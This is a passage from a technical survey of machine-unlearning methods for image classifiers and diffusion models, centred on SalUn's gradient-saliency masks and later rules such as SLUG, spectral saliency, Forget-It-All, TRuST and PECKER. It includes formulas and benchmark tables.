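|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | +2 | 0.48 |
| 2 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | +5 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.10 | +0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | −1 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.80 | −1.20 | 1.20 | 1 | −3 | 0.83 |
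| 5 | −0.40 | +0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | +1 | −0.40 |
| 6 | 0.30 | −0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | +1 | 0.29 |
| 7 | −0.60 | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | −2 | −0.60 |
| 8 | 0.20 | +0.70 | 0.70 | 1 | +4 | 0.16 |

The two middle absolute values are 0.30 and 0.60, so the median is 0.45 and only weights 1, 4, 6 and 8 may change. Gradient reversal would raise weight 1, because its forget-set gradient is positive, but the relabelling step lowers it. Weight 2 has the largest training gradient but does not change, because the mask is based on a different loss.

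### What the mask can and cannot protect

If the masked step were a reversal step, it would raise the forget loss by about $\eta\sum g_i^2$, summed over the free weights. In the example, the sum is 3.10 for the four free weights and 3.24 for all eight, so the step keeps 96% of its effect on the forget loss while changing only half the weights. No other choice of four weights would keep more, although this holds only for a small first step, before the gradients change.

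By the same arithmetic, the frozen weights would hardly have moved under plain reversal, so freezing them would make little difference. Freezing matters more in SalUn, partly because training follows a different gradient, which would have moved weight 2 furthest without the mask. The optimiser probably matters too. Fan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Weights with small gradients can therefore move nearly as far as those with large ones, so without a mask almost the whole network would shift.

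The retain set is not used to build the mask. If a weight is important for both garbage trucks and delivery vans, its forget-set gradient is large and the mask allows unlearning to change it. Only the retain loss then protects the model's ability to generate vans. Ranking weights by gradient did help in one test on airplanes, where a random mask gave noisy images for the airplane prompt and worse images of several other classes.

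### The relabelling objective

For image generation, SalUn minimises

$$L_{\text{SalUn}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c') - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2 + \beta L_r(\theta)$$

Here $x_t$ is a noisy picture from the forget set, $c$ is the target prompt, $c'$ is a different prompt, and $L_r$ is the ordinary diffusion loss on the retain set. For a noisy picture of a garbage truck, for example, the network predicts the noise once given "garbage truck" and once given "church", and the first term penalises the difference between the two predictions. When this term is zero, the model makes the same prediction for both prompts on these images. The coefficient $\beta$ weights the retain loss.

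Like the loss in Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), this one cannot fall below zero, so it doesn't run away as reversal's does. Unlike ESD, it also names a replacement, and the replacement survives classifier-free guidance. Write $\hat\varepsilon(c)$ for the guided prediction with prompt $c$. The guidance formula gives

$$\hat\varepsilon(c)-\hat\varepsilon(c') = w\,\big[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c')\big]$$

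If the two predictions match, the guided predictions also match at every guidance strength. ESD's target lacks this property. If SalUn matches them only approximately, guidance enlarges the remaining difference.

The formula doesn't fix the prediction for either the target prompt or "church", so training could reduce the first term by changing what the model draws for "church", or by making it ignore prompts altogether. Retained pictures of churches prevent this by training the model to keep drawing churches for that prompt. An implementation can also treat the "church" prediction as a constant, so that only the prediction for the target prompt has to change.

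The first term trains the model's response to the target prompt only on noisy pictures of the target. At the highest noise levels, these look much like the pure noise from which generation starts, so training covers the early steps well. But once the sampler has begun to form a church, its image no longer resembles a noisy garbage truck, and success depends on how well the new response to "garbage truck" carries over to images outside the forget set.

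Fan and colleagues' paper describes relabelling as pairing the target prompt with an image of something else, while their conference slides describe it as pairing the target's images with another prompt. The obvious way to make a classifier unlearn a truck photo is to give the photo a wrong label, and SalUn's classifier version does this with a random label. In a generator the direction matters, because ordinary training on truck pictures captioned "church" would teach the model to draw trucks when asked for a church. SalUn's formula avoids this, provided that the target prompt is the one that changes.

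To remove nudity from Stable Diffusion, Fan and colleagues deliberately chose clothed people as the replacement. They had the model generate 800 images of "a photo of a nude person" as the forget set and 800 of "a photo of a person wearing clothes" as the retain set. They built the mask from the nude prompt, then relabelled that prompt to the clothed one. Because the retain set is so narrow, the retain loss directly protects only pictures of clothed people.

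### The procedure and its settings

The complete method runs as follows:

1. Assemble a forget set and a retain set, from real pictures or from the model's own output.
2. Compute the gradient of $L_f$ at the original weights, averaged over the forget set.
3. Take absolute values, find their median, and freeze every weight below it.
4. Draw a batch from the two sets, compute the gradient of $L_{\text{SalUn}}$, multiply it by the mask and take a normal downhill step.
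5. Repeat the previous step with the same mask until training ends.

The mask adds little computation. In the classifier experiments, SalUn took 2.66 minutes, compared with 2.64 for relabelling without a mask.

Fan and colleagues used these settings for the two generators:

| | Small CIFAR-10 model | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training | 1,000 steps | 5 passes over the data |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
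| Batch size | 128 | 8 |
| Retain weight $\beta$ | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Free share | 50% | 50% |
| Denoising steps when generating | 1,000 | 100 |
| Guidance strength | 2.0 | 7.5 |

The free share is the same in both columns, but $\beta$ differs by a factor of 500. The balance between removing the target and preserving everything else therefore needs tuning for each model, even with the mask.

### Adding the mask to gradient reversal

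The mask works with any method that updates weights, including reversal. Fan and colleagues tested it with four methods on a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10, where the task was to forget a random 10% or 50% of the training images. They scored each method by its average gap to a retrained classifier across four measures, so lower is better. The measures are unlearning accuracy, accuracy on the retained images, accuracy on new images, and the share of forgotten images that a membership inference attack classifies as unseen rather than as training images.

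| | 10% forgotten, no mask | 10% forgotten, mask | 50% forgotten, no mask | 50% forgotten, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient reversal | 4.12 | 4.06 | 7.15 | 5.16 |
| Random relabelling | 7.15 | 1.15 | 6.65 | 2.65 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 3.78 | 2.37 | 6.79 | 3.99 |
| Influence unlearning | 4.06 | 3.57 | 5.36 | 4.94 |

Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would differ if the forgotten images had never been in the training data. For relabelling without a mask at 50%, the table above uses the 6.65 from the paper's main results instead of the 4.95 from its mask comparison, because the accuracies in the mask comparison row repeat those from the 10% test.

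For reversal, the mask made almost no difference at 10%, where it raised unlearning accuracy by only 0.15 points. At 50% the average gap fell by two points, but the separate measures are less flattering:

| 50% forgotten | Retrained | Reversal | Masked reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning accuracy | 7.91% | 0.40% | 6.55% |
| Accuracy on retained images | 100.00% | 99.61% | 93.81% |
| Accuracy on new images | 91.72% | 94.34% | 88.54% |
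| Membership attack score | 19.29% | 1.22% | 9.38% |

Adding the mask to gradient reversal increased forgetting but lowered both accuracies. The average improved only because the two measures of forgetting gained more than the accuracies lost. Freezing weights weakens each reversed step, so the extra forgetting probably came from a higher learning rate, a setting that Fan and colleagues chose by search. The mask may have made a higher rate usable, but it did not prevent the loss of accuracy on retained images.

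Nor does a mask put a ceiling on the loss, so an image generator under masked reversal should still diverge, only in fewer directions.

Relabelling benefited far more, which is why Fan and colleagues built SalUn on it. At 10%, nearly all of the six-point gain came from the membership attack. Random labels had made the forgotten images look too unfamiliar, and the attack classified 37.36% of them as unseen, compared with 14.39% when the mask was used and 12.88% for the retrained classifier. Unlearning accuracy came no closer to the retrained value, moving from 2.37 points too high to 2.39 points too low.

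Forgetting a random sample is a poor model for removing a concept, because the forgotten pictures are scattered across every class. When the classifier was made to forget one whole class, SalUn reached 99.91% unlearning accuracy, compared with 89.33% for relabelling without the mask, and kept 99.93% accuracy on the retained images. In this test, the mask made removal stronger without visibly reducing accuracy on the retained images. However, $\ell_1$-sparse unlearning had the same average gap as SalUn, 0.56, so the result doesn't show that gradients are the best way to choose weights.

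SalUn preserved accuracy on the retained images less well in Swin-T, a transformer classifier. After unlearning a random tenth of the training data, accuracy on the retained images was 86.27% with SalUn and 98.23% with plain relabelling. After unlearning half the data, the figures were 76.25% and 90.32%. SalUn still had the smaller average gap from the retrained model in both cases because it matched that model more closely on forgetting. Evidently, a mask that lets half the weights change can still allow a large loss of accuracy on the retained images.

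### How many weights to free

Fan and colleagues tested SalUn with 10% to 90% of the weights free to change while removing "airplane" from the small CIFAR-10 generator. At 10%, the model still generated airplanes. At 90%, it no longer did, but image quality fell. The researchers chose 50% as the default.

The test covers one class, and it varies both the share of free weights and the total change to the model. If the learning rate and the number of steps stay the same, a model with fewer free weights changes less in total. The run with 10% free may have failed because it trained too briefly, and the run with 90% free may have changed the model too much because it trained too long. Tuning the learning rate separately for each share would make the comparison fairer.

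Fan and colleagues say that 50% is not the right choice in every case. They searched for the best share of trainable weights in classifiers at several forget-set sizes and found that larger forget sets called for a smaller share. They reason that more forgetting data affects the model more strongly, so more of its weights need to stay frozen.

SalUn's default of leaving half the weights free also failed on one-step generators, a newer kind that turns noise into a finished image in a single pass instead of many denoising steps. *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) reports that image quality collapsed at that setting, so its SalUn baseline freed only 5% of the weights. In Fan and colleagues' test, 10% had been too small a share to remove airplanes. One possible reason for the collapse is that a one-step generator has no later steps in which to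 correct an error. The baseline also applied the mask to the loss that the paper's other baselines used, so "SalUn" in later work can mean the mask without the original relabelling objective.

A variant called SalUn-soft does away with the fixed mask. It trains all the weights but adds a penalty on their total distance from the original values:

$$L_{\text{SalUn}}(\theta) + \mu\,\|\theta-\theta_o\|_1$$

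The double bars with a subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute changes, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. After each ordinary step, the method shrinks every weight's accumulated change $d_i$ towards zero by a fixed amount:

$$d_i \leftarrow \text{sign}(d_i)\,\max\big(|d_i|-\eta\mu,\;0\big)$$

If $\eta\mu$ is 0.01, a change of 0.03 becomes 0.02, and a change of 0.005 becomes zero. Weights that training pulls on only weakly therefore return to their original values. The selection now depends on the loss used in training, which removes the mismatch that froze weight 2 in the example. This method adds another setting to tune, $\mu$, and Fan and colleagues got the best results when they reduced it steadily during training.

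The SalUn paper keeps the fixed mask as the default on the grounds that the soft version did not outperform it. That is true for ResNet-18, where the average gap with a 10% forget set was 1.15 for the fixed mask and 2.19 for the soft version. But in the paper's tables for VGG-16, another image classifier, the soft version has the smaller gap at all five forget-set sizes, for example 0.94 against 1.29 at 10%, so the better choice seems to depend on the network.

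### The 2023 result on CIFAR-10

For image generation, Fan and colleagues compared SalUn on CIFAR-10 with retraining and with ESD:

| | Unlearning accuracy | FID on the other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 100% | 11.69 |
| SalUn | 100% | 11.21 |
| ESD | 100% | 17.37 |

All three removed the target completely by this measure, so they differ only in image quality. SalUn came within half a point of the retrained model, while ESD was almost six points worse. This is good evidence that relabelling with a mask can avoid the collapse that reversal caused in the same kind of generator. The table doesn't break the results down by class, so it cannot show whether vehicles were easier to remove than animals.

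SalUn's slightly lower FID does not show that it is better than retraining, because an earlier version of the table had them in the opposite order. In that version, FID was 20.50 for retraining, 24.53 for SalUn and 47.57 for ESD, and unlearning accuracy was 98.20%, 99.26% and 100%, respectively. SalUn was much closer to the retrained model than ESD in both versions, but the FID scores roughly halved from the earlier version to the later one.

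Later scores on this task also differ from those of 2023. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) follows the same setup and reports baseline FIDs between 18.44 and 29.04, with near-complete forgetting. A new method therefore has to beat SalUn in a fresh run under the same conditions, rather than just improve on the published FID of 11.21.

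## Later rules for choosing weights, layers and directions

To build its mask, SalUn ranks individual weights by their forget-set gradient. It computes this ranking once, before training, without using the retained images. Later methods change one or more of these choices. Some select whole layers, or directions within a layer, and others use a different measure of how much a weight contributes to the concept.

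### One layer and one step

Cai, Tan and Asif (2025), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, introduce SLUG, which changes a single layer and moves it only once. It gives each layer $l$ two scores:

$$\text{importance}(l)=\frac{\|\nabla_{\theta_l}L_{\text{forget}}\|}{\|\theta_l\|},\qquad \text{alignment}(l)=\cos\big(\nabla_{\theta_l}L_{\text{forget}},\,\nabla_{\theta_l}L_{\text{retain}}\big)$$

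Importance is the length of the forget gradient relative to the length of the layer's weights. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the forget and retain gradients. When it is near zero, a small reversed step in that layer barely changes the retain loss, for the same reason that gradient surgery works. Few layers do well on both scores, so SLUG considers only those that no other layer beats on both at once (the Pareto front). In CLIP, the image-and-text model, this narrows hundreds of layers to a handful. The update is

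$$\theta_l \leftarrow \theta_l + \lambda\,\nabla_{\theta_l}L_{\text{forget}}(\theta_o)$$

where $\theta_o$ stands for the original weights. The paper prints a minus sign here, but its objective subtracts the forget loss, so the step has to raise it. A binary search with ten trials sets the step size $\lambda$, checking each trial on a small validation set.

SLUG is a form of gradient reversal, and because it makes a single correction, it is closer to *Unrolling SGD* than the repeated version is. It also avoids the runaway loss because it never recomputes the gradient, so errors can't feed back into later steps. The forget loss also can't exceed 2, since it is one minus the cosine between the embeddings of a target image and its caption. In Stable Diffusion, SLUG edits the text encoder, which is part of a CLIP model, and leaves the weights of the image-generating U-Net unchanged.

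Cai and colleagues tested the choice of layer by removing five celebrities from CLIP, using one step in every case:

| What the step changes | Target recognised | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 73.1% | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| SLUG's layer | 0% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| All layers | 0% | 59.7% | 53.7% |
| Layer chosen by importance alone | 0% | 21.0% | 42.0% |
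| Layer chosen by alignment alone | 0% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| A random layer | 0% | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| Important weights anywhere, as in SalUn | 4.4% | 48.2% | 37.4% |

Choosing a layer by importance alone did more damage than choosing one at random. Changing every layer preserved ImageNet accuracy almost as well as SLUG did, so SLUG's main advantage over that simpler option is that it better preserves other celebrities, the concepts closest to the target.

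SLUG gives up accuracy for speed when the target is an object in Stable Diffusion. Cai and colleagues used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark built on a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned to draw 20 objects in 60 styles:

| Removing one object | SLUG | SalUn |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning accuracy | 75.4% | 86.9% |
| Accuracy on other objects | 77.5% | 96.4% |
| Accuracy on styles | 81.2% | 99.6% |
| Time | 39 seconds | 667 seconds |
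| Memory | 3.6 GB | 30.8 GB |

SLUG and SalUn removed styles equally well, at about 86%, but SalUn again preserved more. SLUG did far better on the paper's summary score, which is the average distance from the best result, with 0.15 against SalUn's 2.78. Nearly all of SalUn's distance comes from time and memory use.

### Directions within a layer

*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* selects patterns of change that involve many weights at once. A layer's weights form a matrix, and so does their gradient $G$. The singular value decomposition writes that matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

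$$G=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0$$

Each term changes how strongly the layer produces the output pattern $u_i$ in response to the input pattern $v_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ gives the size of that change. At every training step, the method keeps the $k$ strongest terms, drops the others, and moves downhill as usual:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\sum_{i\le k}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

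For image generators, $k$ is half the number of terms. Almost any weight in the layer can still change, but only as part of one of the remaining patterns.

The gradient here is a sum, $G=F+R$. $F$ comes from the forgetting term, such as SalUn's relabelling loss, which falls as the model forgets. $R$ comes from the retain loss. The case for dropping weak terms is that a small sum can hide two large gradients that nearly cancel. Let $p=\|Fv_i\|$ and $q=\|Rv_i\|$ be the strengths of the two gradients along one input pattern, and let $a$ be the cosine of the angle between them. Then

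$$\sigma_i^2=p^2+q^2+2pq\,a$$

If $p$ and $q$ are both 1, perfect agreement gives $\sigma_i=2$ and perpendicular gradients give about 1.41. A value of 0.2 requires $a=-0.98$, so forgetting and retaining pull in almost opposite directions. The paper proves the general version. If $p+q$ is at least $\xi$ and $\sigma_i$ is at most $\rho\xi$, with $\rho$ below $1/\sqrt2$, then

$$a\le 2\rho^2-1<0$$

In the example, $\xi=2$ and $\rho=0.1$, which again gives −0.98. The paper also shows that directions of clear agreement have larger singular values than directions of clear conflict, under the further assumption that neither gradient's strength varies much between directions.

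According to another proposition, such a conflict does harm when $a$ is below minus the ratio of the smaller strength to the larger. A sufficiently small step along the pattern can then lower one loss only by raising the other. With $p=1$ and $q=0.8$, the threshold is −0.8, and a singular value of 0.3 implies $a\approx-0.97$, so the step involves this trade-off.

Together, the two results suggest that a weak direction is likely to involve a harmful conflict, but they don't guarantee it. When $p=q$, the threshold is −1, and no cosine can fall below that. In the example with $\sigma_i=0.2$, the step lowers both losses slightly, because the small remainder of the two opposing gradients still points slightly along each of them.

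This loophole does not exist for single weights, where a gradient can only be positive or negative. If a weight has a forgetting gradient of +5.0 and a retain gradient of −4.8, they add up to 0.2, so a downhill step lowers the weight by $0.2\eta$. To a first approximation, the forgetting loss falls by $5.0\times0.2\eta=1.0\eta$ and the retain loss rises by $4.8\times0.2\eta=0.96\eta$, nearly as much. The paper's proposition for single weights says that such a trade-off occurs whenever the magnitude of the summed gradient is smaller than the two gradients' magnitudes added together and the step is small enough.

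*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* uses this to explain why SalUn's masks work. But the proposition is about weights with a small combined gradient, and SalUn ranks weights by the forget-set gradient alone. If the weight in the example also has a large forget-set gradient, SalUn lets it change, although the proposition recommends freezing it. The argument therefore supports a different method, in which the mask is built from the combined gradient. The paper also cites Ding and colleagues, who argue that masks should come from retained data, to protect features that the forget and retained sets share.

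A more direct rule would measure $a$ for each direction and drop the directions with the worst conflicts. The paper rejects this as too slow because it requires separate forgetting and retain gradients at every step. The decomposition itself adds little time. On Stable Diffusion or the small CIFAR-10 generator, the gradient matrices are modest in size, and 100 training steps took about 40 seconds, almost the same as SalUn.

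In image generators, the rule improved quality without weakening removal. Across five CIFAR-10 classes, average FID fell from 20.6 with SalUn to 15.7. Across the ten Imagenette classes, it fell from 1.55 to 1.24, and the classifier recognised the target in 0.2% of images under both methods. The CIFAR-10 run used a learning rate of 0.00001, a tenth of SalUn's original setting. If the SalUn baseline kept the original rate, the lower rate could explain part of the gain. The method applied the decomposition only to convolutions in the CIFAR-10 model and cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion, and used SalUn-style masks for the other layers.

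The classifier results fit the theory less well. After a ResNet-18 unlearned a random half of CIFAR-10, the average gap to a retrained model fell from 3.91 to 3.21, but accuracy also fell, from 97.4% to 94.9% on the retained images and from 91.3% to 89.4% on new images. The whole improvement came from stronger forgetting, although in theory removing conflicts should mainly protect the retained images.

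### Contrasting prompts and pruning the weights

A weight with a large gradient may do general work that every picture needs. Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Forget-It-All*, look for weights that matter more when the prompt names the target. They compare prompts such as "a golf ball on the table" and "a table". For the weight $W_{ij}$ that connects input $j$ to output $i$ in a layer, the basic score is

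$$U_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|\cdot\frac{|\langle X_j,Y_i\rangle|}{\|X_j\|\,\|Y_i\|}$$

where $X_j$ and $Y_i$ list the input's and output's activations at every position in the image. The first two factors measure how much signal the connection carries. The fraction measures how closely the input's pattern matches the output's. None of this needs a gradient. The contrast between the prompts then gives

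$$S_{ij}=\max\big(0,\;\mu_{\text{concept}}-\mu_{\text{base}}-s_{\text{base}}\big)$$

The two $\mu$ terms are the average scores with and without the concept, and $s_{\text{base}}$ is the standard deviation without it. A weight that averages 0.9 with the golf ball and 0.5 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.1, scores 0.3.

For each weight, the method combines the average of $S_{ij}$ over all denoising steps with the share of steps at which the weight ranks near the top, so that a brief spike doesn't decide the result. It then selects weights that rank highly both among the inputs to their own output and within the whole layer, and sets them to zero instead of training them. It prunes fewer than 0.3% of the weights, whereas SalUn adjusts half of them.

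Some weights score highly for many targets, and pruning them ruins images in general. When removing several concepts at once, Forget-It-All therefore counts how many targets each weight scores highly for, and leaves the weight unpruned if that number exceeds a set fraction of the targets. This protects shared weights without any retained images, but it requires more than one target, and the targets need to be varied. If they were ten breeds of dog, the weights for dogs in general would count as shared and would not be pruned.

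Deng and colleagues used Forget-It-All to remove all ten Imagenette classes together. A classifier still recognised the targets in 1.9% of images, compared with 23.2% for SalUn and 90.3% for the original model. SalUn's failures were concentrated in three classes: tench (92.2%), gas pump (58.7%) and cassette player (34.3%). On general prompts, the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, was similar for Forget-It-All (29.6) and SalUn (29.9), and higher for the original model (31.4).

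When only five classes were removed, Forget-It-All erased them more thoroughly than SalUn but preserved the other five no better. It left 2.1% of the target images recognisable, while SalUn left 15.3%, based on the average of its class scores, although the paper prints 22.3%. In the classes that should have survived, the classifier recognised about 76% of images with Forget-It-All and 77% with SalUn, compared with 94% for the original model. ConceptPrune, an earlier pruning method, removed the targets almost as completely as Forget-It-All but preserved only about 54% of the images in the other classes. Deng and colleagues expect Forget-It-All's image quality to suffer when the number of targets reaches the hundreds, because the method must prune more weights.

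### Following the concept as the model changes

Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, object that SalUn's mask goes out of date. They found that the set of important weights changed after every training step. They also argue that an error in predicted noise is only loosely connected to whether the picture shows the concept. Their method, TRuST, generates an image from the target prompt, computes the CLIP score between the two, and takes the gradient of that score. A weight may change if

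$$|g_i|>\mu_g+2s_g$$

where $\mu_g$ and $s_g$ are the mean and standard deviation of the absolute gradients. TRuST considers only the key, query and value weights in cross-attention, and it rebuilds the mask at every step.

Training then minimises one of two losses. Both include the usual noise-prediction loss $L_r$ on retained images:

$$L_{\text{CIP}}=\beta\sum_i m_i+L_r,\qquad L_{\text{CSR}}=\beta\log\left|\frac{\partial\varepsilon_\theta}{\partial\theta}\right|+L_r$$

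The concept influence penalty (CIP) reduces the number of weights in the mask, and concept sensitivity reduction (CSR) makes the predicted noise less sensitive to those weights. As written, the count in CIP changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and an implementation needs a smooth substitute. Both use the update $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,(m\odot\nabla L)$, where $m$ is the current mask.

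Mansi and colleagues also built SalUn++, which keeps SalUn's noise-based score but recomputes the mask at every step:

| Method | Training steps | Hours on one A100 |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 1,300 | 2 |
| SalUn++ | 900 | 6 |
| TRuST with CIP | 100 | 0.72 |
| TRuST with CSR | 60 | 0.25 |

Refreshing the mask reduced the number of steps by about a third but tripled the time. SalUn++ also did less damage to other concepts than SalUn, which supports the claim that a fixed mask becomes outdated. The much larger saving with TRuST is harder to attribute to a single change, because TRuST changes both the score and the training loss.

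The main test measured how often adversarial prompts could recover nudity after it was removed. UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that optimises prompts against the edited model, succeeded 1.2% of the time against TRuST with CIP and 32.0% of the time against SalUn. FID on ordinary prompts rose by 0.016 with TRuST and by 27.3 with SalUn. Part of the FID difference may come from the retained images. TRuST used 350 pictures covering 80 everyday concepts, while SalUn's original nudity experiment retained only pictures of clothed people. Mansi and colleagues saw the effect of omitting a retain loss when they removed "dog". The model's images of cats also got worse, while those of mountains and rocks were unaffected.

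They also tried zeroing the selected weights without any training, much as Forget-It-All does. Zeroing 23 weights removed Van Gogh's style but damaged unrelated pictures. The model still drew dogs after the 14 weights selected for "dog" were zeroed. Forget-It-All zeroes far more weights, about 2.6 million (0.3% of a U-Net with 860 million), so these results don't contradict it. Evidently, a few weights with extreme gradients do not hold a whole object, even if they are useful places to begin changing it.

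### Masks in one-step generators

SalUn's default mask ruined image quality in one-step generators, and a free share of 5% still gave poor results. The table gives averages from *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* for removing automobiles, frogs and ships from two CIFAR-10 generators, a consistency trajectory model (CTM) and MeanFlow:

| | CTM: reduction in target images | CTM: FID | MeanFlow: reduction in target images | MeanFlow: FID |
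|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 4.6 | – | 8.0 |
| Gradient reversal | 74.2% | 147.0 | 79.9% | 70.7 |
| SalUn mask, 5% free | 60.8% | 42.0 | 75.8% | 32.7 |
| Optimal transport | 85.5% | 7.0 | 92.4% | 19.5 |

The last row shows the paper's own method, which penalises images that resemble the target's average features and keeps the overall mix of images close to the original model's. The SalUn mask did less damage than plain reversal but also removed less of the target. The researchers adapted their baselines to work without the original retained images, which removed a safeguard SalUn normally relies on. A smaller mask can't make up for its absence because, as *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* points out, a mask determines which weights move and leaves the loss unchanged.

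*PECKER* (Ma, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a mask can work in a one-step generator when training also covers the other classes. It builds on an existing method called score forgetting distillation, in which a frozen copy of the original diffusion model acts as a teacher for the one-step generator and an auxiliary network tracks what the generator currently produces. The generator learns to match the teacher's response to the same label for retained classes, and to a replacement label for the target, such as "automobile" for "airplane". The generator generates its own training images, so the original data isn't needed.

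PECKER adds a SalUn-style mask, computed from the noise-prediction gradient on the forget set, and applies it only when the batch shows the target:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,(m\odot\nabla L)\ \text{ for the target},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla L\ \text{ for retained classes}$$

Training can therefore update every weight to preserve the other classes, but only the selected weights to forget the target class. When Ma and colleagues removed airplanes from a CIFAR-10 generator, unlearning accuracy rose from 93.7% without the mask to 98.8% with it, and FID stayed about the same (5.71 and 5.81). On STL-10, a similar dataset with larger images, accuracy rose from 99.2% to 99.5% and FID improved from 20.8 to 19.5. They tested only airplanes on each dataset. They also don't state the mask's threshold, so the share of weights it selects can't be compared with the 5% above.

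The method also removed celebrities from Stable Diffusion, partly by generating images without faces. For Brad Pitt prompts, 18.9% of images had no detectable face, compared with 10.4% for the original model and 1.8% for the method without a mask.

### How the rules compare

Retained data can affect the choice of weights, the training that follows, or both. The table's last column refers only to the choice of weights.

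| Rule | What it measures | Cost | Retained data used to choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | Forget-set gradient of each weight | One gradient calculation, then full training | No |
| SLUG | Importance and gradient alignment of each layer | One gradient for each set, then ten trial step sizes | Yes |
| Spectral saliency | Strength of each direction in the combined gradient | A matrix decomposition at every step; total time close to SalUn's | Yes |
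| Forget-It-All | Extra signal when the prompt names the target | Generating images with and without the target; no training | No |
| TRuST | Effect of each weight on the match between prompt and image | A new image and gradient at every step, but few steps | No |
| PECKER | Forget-set gradient of each weight | Repeated masks and an auxiliary network during distillation | No |

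## Whether the mask picks out weights that belong to the concept

Choosing weights by their gradients makes most sense if each concept has weights of its own. Fan and colleagues built SalUn on a version of this idea, and later work still uses it. The method in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) multiplies each weight by its gradient, makes only the 5% with the largest products trainable, and treats them as the parts of the network relevant to the concept, such as the cross-attention layers.

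A mask can help even if the weights it selects don't belong to the concept. It might work because it lets fewer weights change, or because it reduces the conflict between forgetting and retaining that *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* describes. Comparing a masked run with an unmasked one therefore doesn't test whether the selected weights belong to the concept. A random mask of the same size is a better comparison, and it should do worse if the concept has its own weights. Two masks computed from different pictures of the same concept should also agree closely, unlike masks for different concepts.

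### SalUn's random-mask test

Fan and colleagues compared SalUn's mask with a random one while removing airplanes from their small CIFAR-10 generator. With the random mask, the four sample images for the airplane prompt were noisy, which the researchers interpreted as over-forgetting. Several samples of other classes also looked worse than with SalUn's mask. They concluded that choosing the right weights matters for unlearning in image generators.

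Fan and colleagues tested the random mask on only one target, and their evidence is visual, with no unlearning accuracy or FID. A single training run can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the mask, and the random mask might have needed a different learning rate.

*Boosting Alignment for Post-Unlearning Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) questions whether a saliency map in a diffusion model can select only the neurons for one class. In its CIFAR-10 experiment, SalUn's FID was comparable to that of other methods, but a classifier recognised fewer of the images it generated for the retained classes. The paper attributes this mainly to random relabelling, so the result does not directly test the mask.

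### A matched comparison in classifiers

In July 2026, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues published the first controlled test that separated the mask from the rest of SalUn, in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and made them forget one class at a time, using relabelling and a retain loss. The three conditions allowed changes to half the weights chosen by SalUn's mask, half chosen at random, or all the weights. Each condition used the same starting model, loss, learning rate and ten training passes. They tested all ten classes with three random seeds, giving 30 runs per condition, and then repeated the experiment on ten CIFAR-100 classes.

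Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 0% in all three conditions, so the mask did not show the advantage over plain relabelling that it had in Fan and colleagues' class-removal test.

Habbati and colleagues then looked for traces of the class inside the network. Just before its final layer, ResNet-18 represents each image as 512 numbers, called features. They averaged the features of five images from the forgotten class to make a prototype, then measured how often they could recognise new images of that class by their closeness to the prototype. A high score means that the network still groups the images together, even though its final layer no longer predicts the class.

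| | Recovery, CIFAR-10 | Recovery, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.3% | 67.9% |
| Saliency mask | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random mask | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| No mask | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, unlearning with either the saliency mask or the random mask left the class almost as recoverable as before. Retraining reduced recovery by more than half.

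An ordinary significance test can't establish that two methods are equally good, because it may fail to find a difference simply for lack of data. Habbati and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test. They first set a margin of five percentage points, roughly the amount by which results vary between seeds. They then tested whether the data could rule out a true difference of −5 points or lower, and separately one of +5 points or higher. Rejecting both possibilities establishes equivalence within the margin. With $\bar d$ for the average difference between two masks over $n$ classes and $s$ for the standard deviation of those differences, the two test statistics are

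$$t_1=\frac{\bar d+5}{s/\sqrt n},\qquad t_2=\frac{\bar d-5}{s/\sqrt n}$$

On CIFAR-10, the per-class differences (saliency mask minus random mask) have mean $\bar d=-0.6$ and standard deviation $s\approx1.9$ across $n=10$ classes. The test statistics are about 7.4 and −9.5, far beyond the ±1.83 needed at the 5% level. The estimated range for the true difference is about −1.7 to +0.5 points, which is narrower than the margin.

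The CIFAR-100 scores don't show whether the mask picks out weights that belong to the concept. Differences between the masks varied so much from class to class that a reliable comparison would have needed about 40 classes. Recovery was also no lower after retraining than after unlearning, so on this dataset it is a poor measure of how thoroughly a method removed the class.

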